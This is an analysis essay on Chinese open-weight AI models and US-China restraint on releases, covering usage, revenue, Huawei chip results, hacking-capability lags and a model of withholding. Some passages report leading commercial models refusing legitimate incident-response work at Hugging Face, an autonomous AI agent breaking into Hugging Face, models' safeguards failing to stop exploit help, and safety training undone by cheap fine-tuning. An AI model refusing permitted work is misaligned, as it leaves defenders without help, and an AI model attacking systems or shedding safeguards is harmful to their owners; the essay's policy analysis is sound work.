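OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models, handled 252 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*. Chinese models in its ranking processed about 166 trillion, 11.9 times as many as the ranked American models. That implies about 14 trillion for the American models and leaves about 72 trillion for models outside the comparison. The figures are good evidence that developers who compare models choose Chinese ones, but they don't measure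 shares of the world market because they exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

Price is an obvious reason for that choice. In September 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, and Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Global Times, a state newspaper that took both figures from the companies' price lists. The gap in cost per completed task may be wider or narrower, because one model may need more tokens or fail more often. The low prices also limit what Chinese developers earn from this use.

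| Company | Amount | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | 17.9 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) | Revenue from AI products, July to September 2026 |
| Z.ai | 954 million yuan ($142 million) | Total revenue, January to June 2026 |
| MiniMax | $117 million | Total revenue, January to June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | About 475 million yuan | Revenue from January to July 2026, as reported by The Information |
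| Moonshot | $1 billion | Annual recurring revenue in October 2026, according to people familiar with the matter |

Moonshot's figure is not directly comparable with the others. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) traditionally counts a year's worth of subscriptions, but some AI companies annualize recent sales of every kind. 晚点LatePost notes that Z.ai and MiniMax have not clearly explained which method they use. Z.ai reported an ARR of $1.6 billion in August, more than five times its annualized first-half revenue. Fast growth could explain much of the difference, but customers who use many tokens in August may use fewer by December.

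Alibaba's figure, from Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026), also covers more than access to Qwen. It includes what other firms pay for computing capacity to train and run their own systems, and Alibaba doesn't publish what each model earns. Its AI revenue for three months was still almost 19 times what Z.ai earned in six months.

### Who would lose from restraint, and who might gain

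Alibaba could limit its open releases more easily than the start-ups could. Its cloud and computing business took in 60.97 billion yuan in the September quarter, up 53% from a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. That business is profitable and can sell closed models as well as open ones. With a closed model, Alibaba doesn't have to compete with other clouds that host the same weights. It kept Qwen 3 Max closed for reasons like these.

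Alibaba, however, has not committed to keeping its flagship models closed. In August 2026 it released the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8, one of its largest models, and Reuters reports that it wants revenue-sharing agreements with that model's major users too. It has also published a small Qwen 4 model, but that doesn't show what it will do with the largest one. Alibaba may be deciding case by case whether a model will earn more if it is kept exclusive or released openly as advertising. A release rule would take away that choice, which has some value even to a company that often keeps its models closed.

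ByteDance might gain from restraint. It keeps its Doubao models closed, so it competes with free models without the benefits of publishing its own. If the government stopped Moonshot and DeepSeek from publishing their best work, ByteDance would face less of that competition and would not have to change how it releases Doubao. When Beijing asks large companies for advice, it should consider that some of them have a commercial interest in stricter rules for their rivals.

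Z.ai's position has changed since 2025, when closed release looked very damaging because the company lacked a large cloud. Most of its revenue now comes from customers who use its models over the internet, on computing power that Z.ai pays for, and they could continue to do so if it stopped publishing weights. Growth would be harder. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* reports that shortages of computing power at busy times have affected Z.ai's service quality, and that the company is exploring partnerships with global cloud providers. Under a closed-only rule, Z.ai could still license the weights privately to Amazon, but only if the agreement and Chinese export law allowed it.

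Moonshot's K3 brought in business before its weights became public on 27 July. The day after the model's launch, Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, said that annual recurring revenue from business customers had multiplied and had made its largest one-day jump ever. This is useful evidence about delaying the release of weights, but it probably makes withholding them permanently look more attractive than it is, because customers knew that the weights were coming. Some may have signed up because they could later move the model to their own machines or to another provider.

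DeepSeek would have less money at stake, since it earned about half as much in seven months as Z.ai did in six and its prices are low. It would mostly lose reach, which is hard to replace for a company known for models that anyone can use. Future companies could lose even more, but they cannot yet lobby the ministry. Z.ai and DeepSeek became known abroad through open releases, and a start-up founded in 2027 under a strict rule would need another way to persuade new users to try its model.

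### Adoption at home and demand for Chinese chips

Chinese government offices, banks and the military have reason to want the weights themselves, because they can then run the model offline and train it further on confidential data, and no supplier can cut them off. Cheung and Wang say this is why open weights fit Beijing's idea of security so well. At least 72 local government agencies had built DeepSeek models into their systems by March 2025, according to a report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite. That count is old, and an agency may install a model that its staff rarely use.

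A ministry doesn't need public weights for this, because Z.ai could deliver the weights under a contract that forbids copying, as it does when it installs a model on a client's premises. The fall in sales of such installations might mean that Chinese clients are happy to use hosted models. It could also mean that they now install the free weights without paying Z.ai, in which case closing the models would bring back some of that business. Smaller firms and universities, which don't have the money or the lawyers for a private contract, would lose more than ministries if the models were closed.

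Free models also help sell Chinese chips. Buyers of AI chips want popular models to run well on them. Nvidia's great advantage is CUDA, the software most AI developers use to program its chips. When a company publishes its model's weights, Huawei and its competitors can adapt their software to the model without asking anyone. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May that Chinese products were quickly eroding Nvidia's software advantage. He also said it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's and that production capacity remained a constraint.

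DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures on this in December 2026, along with the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Both sets of results below are for live customer traffic with inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens. DeepSeek did not name the rival chip, but HK01 reports that people in the industry generally take it to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

| Measure | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival |
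| --- | --- | --- |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Output speed for one request | 138 tokens a second | 239 tokens a second |
| Revenue per chip per hour, at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

A Huawei chip therefore earned about 37% as much per hour. That might still be good business if the chip cost less than 37% as much to buy, power and maintain, but Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out that DeepSeek did not give these costs. The figures do show that a Chinese chip can serve many real users at an acceptable speed, which matters a lot to a government that expects further American controls. Z.ai says it tested its cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on Chinese chips.

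It is less clear how much of this depends on public release. According to Sharma, eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's main model of spring 2026 running on their products the day it came out. They almost certainly needed early access to the model or detailed information about it. DeepSeek and the chipmakers can evidently cooperate in private, and would presumably continue to do so under a rule against publishing weights. DeepSeek could also keep publishing the software that runs its models on Huawei's chips, because that code is separate from the weights.

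Withholding its best open models would make it harder for China to sell AI hardware abroad. A university in Egypt that is considering Huawei servers can now choose among many free Chinese models to run on them. If the best models were available only through a private contract, the servers would be less attractive. The loss would come mainly in the future, because Chinese chipmakers can't yet meet demand at home. Sharma also notes that moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, so a popular Qwen model doesn't force anyone to buy Huawei hardware.

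### Xi's offer to developing countries

In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai. They signed up at the World AI Conference there, the same week Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Xi made a set of promises to developing countries in his conference speech, and the planning ministry added an eight-point action plan. The stated aim is to close the "intelligence gap" between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't.

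Cheung and Wang compare the new body to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded more than a decade earlier. The bank offered members loans, while the AI organisation mainly offers access to models. They add that China has already provided this benefit, since the models are free to download. Beijing can therefore show results without waiting for a bureaucracy to approve projects, but countries can use Qwen without joining the organisation or agreeing with China. The organisation can still offer its members help with using the models and the expectation that better ones will follow.

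Chinese institutions and companies also offer training. Beijing's 2025 governance plan promised to build AI skills in developing countries. Huawei has pledged to train 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Sharma. American companies run similar programmes. The pledges don't show how many people will finish a course or what they will do afterwards, but engineers who trained on Huawei's cloud will probably find it easier to recommend.

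The best-documented case of adoption is Singapore, whose national AI programme built a recent language model on Qwen. The choice was meaningful because the programme had to put its own data and engineers into the model. But Singapore is a rich country with other options. The leading regional models elsewhere in Southeast Asia also deliberately combine American and Chinese bases to avoid depending on either country. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt, where it also launched an Arabic language model, and it markets DeepSeek in its cloud services in South Africa. Neither example shows how many people use these services.

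American companies also use Chinese models. According to Global Times, Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta had used Qwen alongside other models to train a system code-named Avocado. If the report is accurate, Meta's use of Qwen is evidence of the model's technical quality, but it doesn't show that Meta has become more sympathetic to Beijing. Showing that open releases bring China political influence would require separate evidence.

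### Do downloads become political influence?

Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, thinks countries that adopt China's free models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it", in Cheung and Wang's translation. He considers this more persuasive than exporting rules alone. Some American officials fear the same influence. Emily Weinstein of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warns of "a Huawei model on steroids" in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. She means that countries could come to rely on cheap Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems.

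Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, makes the most detailed comparison with telecoms. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network, without requiring the country to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded enormous contracts without competition, and it took more than a decade to repay the money. To regain some bargaining power, it eventually split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei, another Chinese company.

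Depending on a weight file, however, is very different from depending on a base station. Removing Chinese equipment from rural American networks will cost an estimated $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished after six years. No supplier can switch off a weight file that somebody has already downloaded. Sharma accepts that the comparison fails for the weights themselves, and uses the word "shopper" for a ministry that can retrain its system on an American model next quarter.

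She thinks a country that has downloaded the file can still come to depend on Chinese suppliers. If its engineers know only Qwen, its computers use Huawei chips and its government programs run on a Chinese cloud, leaving is much harder than downloading another model. The country also needs the next release, because a model that was good in 2026 will be poor in 2029, and the supplier's power would come from the models it hasn't yet released.

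This is plausible as a forecast, but the evidence so far is thin. Neither Weinstein nor Sharma names a government that has changed its policy because it uses a Chinese AI model. The clearest political pressure in Sharma's account came from the United States. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system combining DeepSeek's model and Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Malaysia's interest in a Chinese model had given Beijing no visible way to prevent the withdrawal.

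In the commercial talks over Kimi K3, a share of up to 30% would be a good price for Moonshot, but Microsoft could drop the model if sales stopped, and Washington was already considering a blacklist. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, therefore makes a large claim when he says in Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* that a deal would bring a Chinese model into mainstream American sales channels "as a rule-setter".

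Chinese models probably earn China goodwill, especially when the United States restricts its own. After Washington put export controls on Anthropic's newest models in 2026, Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, said much of the world would now be somewhat more likely to prefer Chinese open-weight models. Governments that worry about a foreign supplier cutting them off have good reason to want their own copy of the weights. But this goodwill depends on China continuing to release open models, and it gives Beijing little leverage, since the attraction of an open model is that its maker can't take it away.

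A closed Chinese model would give Beijing more control over each user but would probably attract fewer users. Chinese scholars worry about this kind of control in foreign closed models, and officials in Brazil or Kenya can reason the same way. China might prefer closed models as leverage over a country that already depended on its cloud, but open models are better suited to winning countries over.

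### What each form of restraint would cost China

Testing before release would take a developer little staff time and computing power, though a bad result might embarrass it. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, DeepSeek has already accepted tests in its December policy, which it presents as a way to manage the risks of open weights while preserving their value. A foreign bank or hospital might even prefer a model that comes with a credible test report.

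China would lose more from a delay, depending on its length and on who else observed it. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April and K3 in July, so a six-month delay would have held back K2.5's weights until K3, two versions newer, was already on sale. Developers who wanted the latest version would have to pay Moonshot for it, which could raise its revenue if it had enough chips to serve them or could license the model to other clouds. Researchers and foreign governments would still get a free model, but an older one. If every Chinese company observed the same delay, none would lose ground to a rival at home, but all would lose some to open models from other countries. A delay of two or three months would do much less harm, because the free models would be only about one version behind.

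Removing dangerous skills from the published weights would hurt some companies more than others. Z.ai has tried to distinguish itself through coding and cybersecurity, and it says that GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of finding weaknesses in software, though it was worse at complicated attacks. If an agreement covered hacking skills, Z.ai would have to weaken one of its main selling points in the published version, though it could sell the full version through its own service. Companies known for other strengths, such as Alibaba, whose models support many languages, would lose little.

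A capability threshold would affect the same companies first but would not restrict most models. The smaller models are the ones people can run on their own machines, so they probably account for a large part of the derivatives and local projects that make Chinese AI popular abroad. China would give up the prestige of releasing the most capable open-weight model, as Moonshot did in July. That would hurt Moonshot, a start-up about to sell shares, though it could still announce such a model and charge for access.

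China would lose far more if every new model were closed, because that would include the small ones. Singapore would have needed a private agreement to build on Qwen if it had been closed. Alibaba and ByteDance could manage, but DeepSeek and new start-ups would lose open release, which is how Chinese companies have become known abroad. If companies could still deliver models privately, they would keep much of their business with large customers and chipmakers, but not the users who adopt open models without a contract.

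A full ban that also covered such deliveries and every adapted model would harm Chinese users too. Beijing could hardly expect thousands of domestic firms to download a model freely without anyone posting it abroad. It would have to restrict downloads at home, and so lose much of the rapid adoption it wants from open models. Even a generous supply of American chips might not make up for that, because the chips would help a few large developers train models that most Chinese firms could no longer download.

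The way Beijing made the promise could also weaken its influence abroad. China presents its support for open AI as a contrast to American export controls and closed models, as Meinhardt and colleagues describe. If it publicly agreed to withhold models in return for Nvidia chips, governments that had joined the Shanghai organisation a few months earlier could conclude that China had bargained away their access to AI, even if the promise covered only one or two models a year. Beijing could reduce this risk by adopting the same restraint as its own safety rule and explaining it to the organisation's members first. But an American president would then find it harder to show Congress what the United States had gained in exchange for the chips.

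## What the United States would gain from restraint

A president who had to defend giving China access to American chips before Congress could claim three gains. Criminals and other non-state groups would have a harder time getting models with dangerous skills, American developers would face less competition from free Chinese models, and programmers around the world would build less of their software on Chinese models. But a Chinese promise that achieves one of these gains may not achieve the others, and could even make them less likely.

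### Which promise brings which gain

A capability threshold would help against criminals but do little for American companies' revenue. Chinese developers could still sell access to their strongest models at low prices and give the weaker ones away. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. A firm that wants cheap code doesn't need a hacking tool, so GLM-5.3 without its hacking skills would compete with Claude almost as hard as the full version. (Removing those skills might also make it a worse programmer, since finding a bug and exploiting it have a lot in common.)

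Closed release would give American developers more relief from competition, but it would hurt other Americans. Fireworks and Together, two American companies that host open models, served the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 in tests listed by Epoch AI. Such companies would have no new Chinese models to offer, and their customers would lose a cheap option. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to compete with the Chinese developers' own services.

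A threshold or a delay would do little to reduce Chinese influence, because people mostly adapt the smaller models, which would stay free under a threshold and arrive only a few months late under a delay. Washington's best answer to that influence is an American open model good enough to replace Qwen. The security benefit, however, depends on no open model replacing a withheld one, because criminals could use weights from any country. The United States can pursue both aims only if American open models also stay below the level of danger at which Chinese developers have to withhold theirs.

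### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI measured the general lag in May 2026 with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than it. The lag averaged four months, and the gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

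The test was lenient because an open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November, but their margins of error overlap enough that the two could be equal. If an open model must score higher to count as having caught up, the average lag grows to six months.

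Hacking is more relevant to the security gain, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it separately in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In one, models attempted 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five tries at each. In the other, they had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on the short tasks. In the network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

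DeepSeek's V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier. The headline range of four to seven months therefore applies only to the best open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking.

| Measured by | Open models covered | Ability | Lag |
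| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The figures in the table don't form a trend, because the tests differ. Two things also suggest that the true general lag is longer. Developers of open models seem to tune them more for public benchmarks than closed developers do, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that such benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, notes that the standard tests use simple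 setups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to work with, so the results may differ from real use in either direction.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models' hacking ability, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders. It cautions that open models may not repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Results for the newest Chinese models so far support that caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models in joint testing by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had already found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than those American models.

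A criminal may not need the best model, though, and the open ones are cheap and capable enough to interest one. At list prices, a full attempt on the simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's safeguards. These discussions are weak evidence of actual attacks, but they show demand.

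### What a six-month delay would buy

On the short tasks, hacking skills at the level of Opus 4.6 were available only through closed services from February to June 2026, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2. A six-month delay would have extended that period from four months to ten, ending in December. This assumes that every Chinese developer observed the delay, that nobody elsewhere published an equivalent, and that attackers couldn't use the hosted version in the meantime.

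The last assumption is doubtful. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or attacks in the joint test, so a criminal with a Moonshot account could presumably have used it for both from the day of launch. Moonshot can watch for such customers and cut them off. Unless a promise to delay releasing a model's weights also required the developer to do this and to have the model refuse some requests, it would mostly inconvenience people who want to run the model themselves.

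Defenders can fix many vulnerabilities when they have a head start. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic. After Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to Mozilla's own count, reported in CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

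Firefox is a favourable case because it updates itself on most machines, while a hospital may run old software for years. *A year to fix security*, a blog post by jyn, argues that AI can now find and repair flaws faster than people can, and that the hard part is getting the repairs installed.

Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw it repairs. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. In October, Epoch AI found that the open GLM-5.3 could do the same with Firefox fixes that were public but had not reached users, for roughly $1,000 per exploit. Defenders who find many flaws quickly but distribute the fixes slowly may therefore give attackers more flaws to exploit with the next open model.

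Z.ai has already tried a short delay, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough to learn what a model can do, but too short to fix much of the software it can break.

### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this problem mathematically. A developer has a finished AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. It can keep the model behind a controlled service, give it to selected defenders first and publish it later, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none. For each choice, Commey adds up the benefits minus the harm over time, giving less weight to later years, and then subtracts a one-time loss. For open release, this loss reflects that nobody can recall the copies.

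The effect of restraint depends on whether attackers and defenders can find substitutes for the unpublished model. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised gangs, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a comparable one from another country, but defenders such as volunteer software maintainers and small firms often can't. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year, it waits 1/λ years on average, and the probability that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the model therefore adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at time t, where q is the model's usefulness to the group.

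Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers find a substitute for a withheld model at a rate (λ) of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. The probability of still lacking a substitute after a year is 39% for attackers and 50% for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, withholding it harms defenders more, as it would whenever attackers find substitutes faster. However, the rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

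Different rates can easily reverse the result. With a rate of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, publication adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders after a year. Large American companies may be close to this situation, because many can buy access to closed American models that are stronger than anything China publishes. Restraint that benefits these companies could still harm a software maintainer in Kenya whose code they use.

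Opportunistic attackers use whatever is free and have almost no other way to get a capable model. Their λ is close to zero, so publication gives them nearly the full value of the model. The American case for restraint is strongest for this group because a small ransomware gang, unlike a foreign intelligence service, might not find another route.

If sophisticated attackers find substitutes quickly, withholding prevents less of their harm, which strengthens the case for publication. In a simplified version of the model, publication is better than control once λ, the rate at which these attackers find substitutes, exceeds ρθ/(1 − θ). Here ρ is the discount rate, 0.35 in the baseline, and θ is publication's disadvantage when there are no substitutes, as a fraction of the largest improvement that fast substitution could bring. For θ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 per year, which means attackers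 take almost three years on average to find a substitute. For θ = 0.9, it is 3.15 per year, or less than four months on average. If θ is 1 or more, perhaps because free access would create many new criminals, control is better however fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

Commey also ran the full model with 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first policy in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted publication in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they change with the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access came out best in 32.3% of cases with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones. It came out best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when misuse was in the highest quarter.

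The model also gives the chance that defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year and the delay lasts T years, the chance is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T)). The table's three columns of results use, in order, the baseline rates, a slower rate of deployment by defenders, and a faster rate at which attackers find substitutes.

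| Length of delay | Deployment takes 5 months, substitutes a year | Deployment takes 2 years, substitutes a year | Deployment takes 5 months, substitutes 3 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% | 8% |
| Two months | 32% | 7% | 25% |
| Six months | 60% | 18% | 37% |
| One year | 70% | 26% | 38% |

Six months is a reasonable delay to request if defenders install fixes quickly. Doubling it would add little benefit, and almost none if attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere within three months. If defenders are slow, money for installing fixes may help more than a longer delay. The US government has started to help defenders through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse announced in July 2026 that passes AI-assisted vulnerability reports to government and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse has not yet published figures on how fast these recipients repair the flaws.

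Commey's model covers a single developer, so releases by other Chinese companies count as substitutes. A promise by the whole country would close or narrow several routes at once. Because each group's λ is the sum of the rates for all its routes, both attackers and defenders would wait longer. Defenders might lose more, since some attackers could still steal a model and volunteer defenders probably wouldn't.

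If Moonshot alone had withheld Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data, people could still have downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5, which scored 146.6. Without any of the Chinese models, they might have had to fall back on something like OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8. That is almost 11 points below K2.6, a larger difference than the average gap between open and closed models. American developers may have published stronger models since the spring, in which case a Chinese promise would now be worth less.

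### Could restriction make the world less safe?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people who lose access to open models turn to unapproved tools, offshore providers and smuggled hardware, where their use of AI is harder to check. Poorer countries would also become more dependent on foreign clouds, because only 30 countries have public cloud regions that offer the chips AI needs.

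His evidence for this displacement includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. In both cases, what people wanted already existed and they could get it. They can't get weights that have never left Z.ai's servers unless someone steals them. Most people would use an older open model or pay for the hosted one, and it's hard to see why either would be more dangerous than publishing the new weights. The argument is stronger against a full ban, which would also take away small models that do little harm.

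Gomes also points out that closed models are vulnerable. Researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20, using the company's own service for customising models. But OpenAI can screen the examples customers submit or shut the service down, whereas a developer can't control how people modify weights they have downloaded.

A better example for his side comes from July 2026, when an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face. The company's staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker and first tried leading models behind commercial services. These refused, because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence in-house, as Commey recounts. With a six-month delay, the weights of GLM-5.2 would not have been out yet. (OpenAI later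 identified one of its own unreleased models as the main driver of the attack, so an open model had helped to clean up after a closed one.)

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. His argument is stronger for most organisations, since few have Hugging Face's engineers. An easier remedy for the problem that Hugging Face ran into would be for American developers to give known incident responders access to closed models that don't refuse incident-response work, or a private copy of a suitable model.

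### Washington's own support for open models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-source and open-weight models, tighter enforcement of chip controls, and exports of complete American AI systems to allies. Government agencies have their own reasons to want open models. A national security memorandum of June 2026 allows them to adapt open-source systems when ordinary commercial access doesn't suit their work, and directs them to ensure that no vendor can switch off a system they depend on.

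*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) goes further and argues that a government has the most control over a model when it holds the weights itself. Grogan wrote after Washington had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts in February 2026. His point about control is sound, and it is also why Chinese ministries want weights. His claim that open models already match commercial ones for most tasks is harder to reconcile with the lag Epoch AI measured.

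Official support does not extend to Chinese models in government. According to Global Times, an Energy Department notice of 27 October 2026 said the Department of Homeland Security had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and services from their systems and stop buying them. The order cited risks including supply chain and data security. Restraint on releases would not reduce those risks, and closed release could make data security worse for private companies that now run open Chinese models on American servers, as Microsoft's customers do with DeepSeek's R1.

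American developers are divided too, and their positions tend to fit their businesses. Anthropic wants rules that get stricter as models become more capable. jyn notes that Anthropic has a financial motive to discourage the use of open models, but thinks the company is right about the danger. OpenAI told the Senate in 2023 that it supported licensing or registration for the most capable models. In 2025 it published gpt-oss under a permissive licence, after testing how dangerous the model became when trained for harmful uses. Meta has argued for open weights with its Llama models, and acknowledges that it benefits when others build on them.

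Commey explains that none of these companies is a reliable guide to the public interest. Closed-model developers earn more when customers have fewer alternatives, whether or not restricting open models prevents attacks. Open-model developers gain users and influence, while other people suffer most of the harm from misuse.

### What a reciprocal rule would require

Washington could ask China for restraint and keep promoting American open models without contradicting itself, as long as it promoted only models below the agreed threshold. A small American model for hospitals or schools would not undermine a limit on hacking skills. But if an American company published a model as dangerous as the one Moonshot had withheld, criminals would get the capability anyway and the American company would get Moonshot's users. Beijing would then have good reason to treat the request for restraint as a trade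 demand.

A reciprocal rule would need the same tests and the same threshold in both countries. The threshold would have to be a fixed level of ability, such as completing a certain simulated attack. A threshold set relative to the world's best model would favour the Americans, who build most of the leading closed models and could raise the threshold by releasing a better one. Both sides would also have to give the tested model the same tools and computing time, because a model that fails with little computing time may succeed with more.

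The American government would then need a way to stop its own developers. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk covers certain closed models but so far leaves out open ones. A deal would require almost the reverse. A written commitment from the largest companies might be enough at first, since few others can afford to train a model near the frontier. That commitment would not bind a new company, or a university that trained an existing open model to be better at hacking.

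Another possible rule would let American developers publish models up to the level of the best Chinese open model. This would add little immediate danger, because criminals could already download an equally capable model. It would also automatically reciprocate Chinese restraint, since the American limit would stop rising when the Chinese level did. However, the limit, like the levels in DeepSeek's policy, would move with other developers' releases. If Beijing adopted the same rule, one mistaken test result on either side could raise the limit for both, and neither could lower it again once the weights were public.

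## What compute the United States could offer, and whether China wants it

In return for such a rule, Washington could license more chip sales to China or let Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad. It could also relax its controls on the memory and machines that China needs to make its own chips. The times below are rough estimates.

| Payment | Main use | First effect | What Washington could withdraw |
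| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 chips | Running models | Within months | Future deliveries |
| Nvidia H200 or newer chips | Training and running models | Within months | Future deliveries |
| Rented chips abroad | Training and running models | Within weeks, if chips are free | The access itself |
| High-bandwidth memory | Making Chinese AI chips | About a year | Future deliveries |
| Chipmaking machines | Making Chinese chips of all kinds | Several years | Future deliveries, spare parts and servicing |

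Moonshot would benefit most from the third row, but the Chinese government, which would have to make the promise, probably cares more about the last two rows.

### What different Nvidia chips are good for

An AI chip's usefulness depends mainly on how many calculations it can do per second and how fast it can read its memory. Training processes large batches of text at once, so calculation speed is usually the limit. When a model answers a user, it writes one token at a time and must reread its weights from memory for each one, so memory speed often matters more.

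American export rules measure a chip's calculation speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working with. The table uses rounded figures from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed, terabytes per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
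| B200 (the newer Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8.0 |

The H20 has only 15% of the H200's calculation speed but 83% of its memory speed, so it is decent for running trained models for customers but poor for training new ones. A Chinese developer with 10,000 H200s, running at 40% of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, could finish a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, about the size of China's largest so far, in roughly two months.

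The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, used to reject almost all applications to sell such chips to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced this presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but the B200 exceeds both limits.

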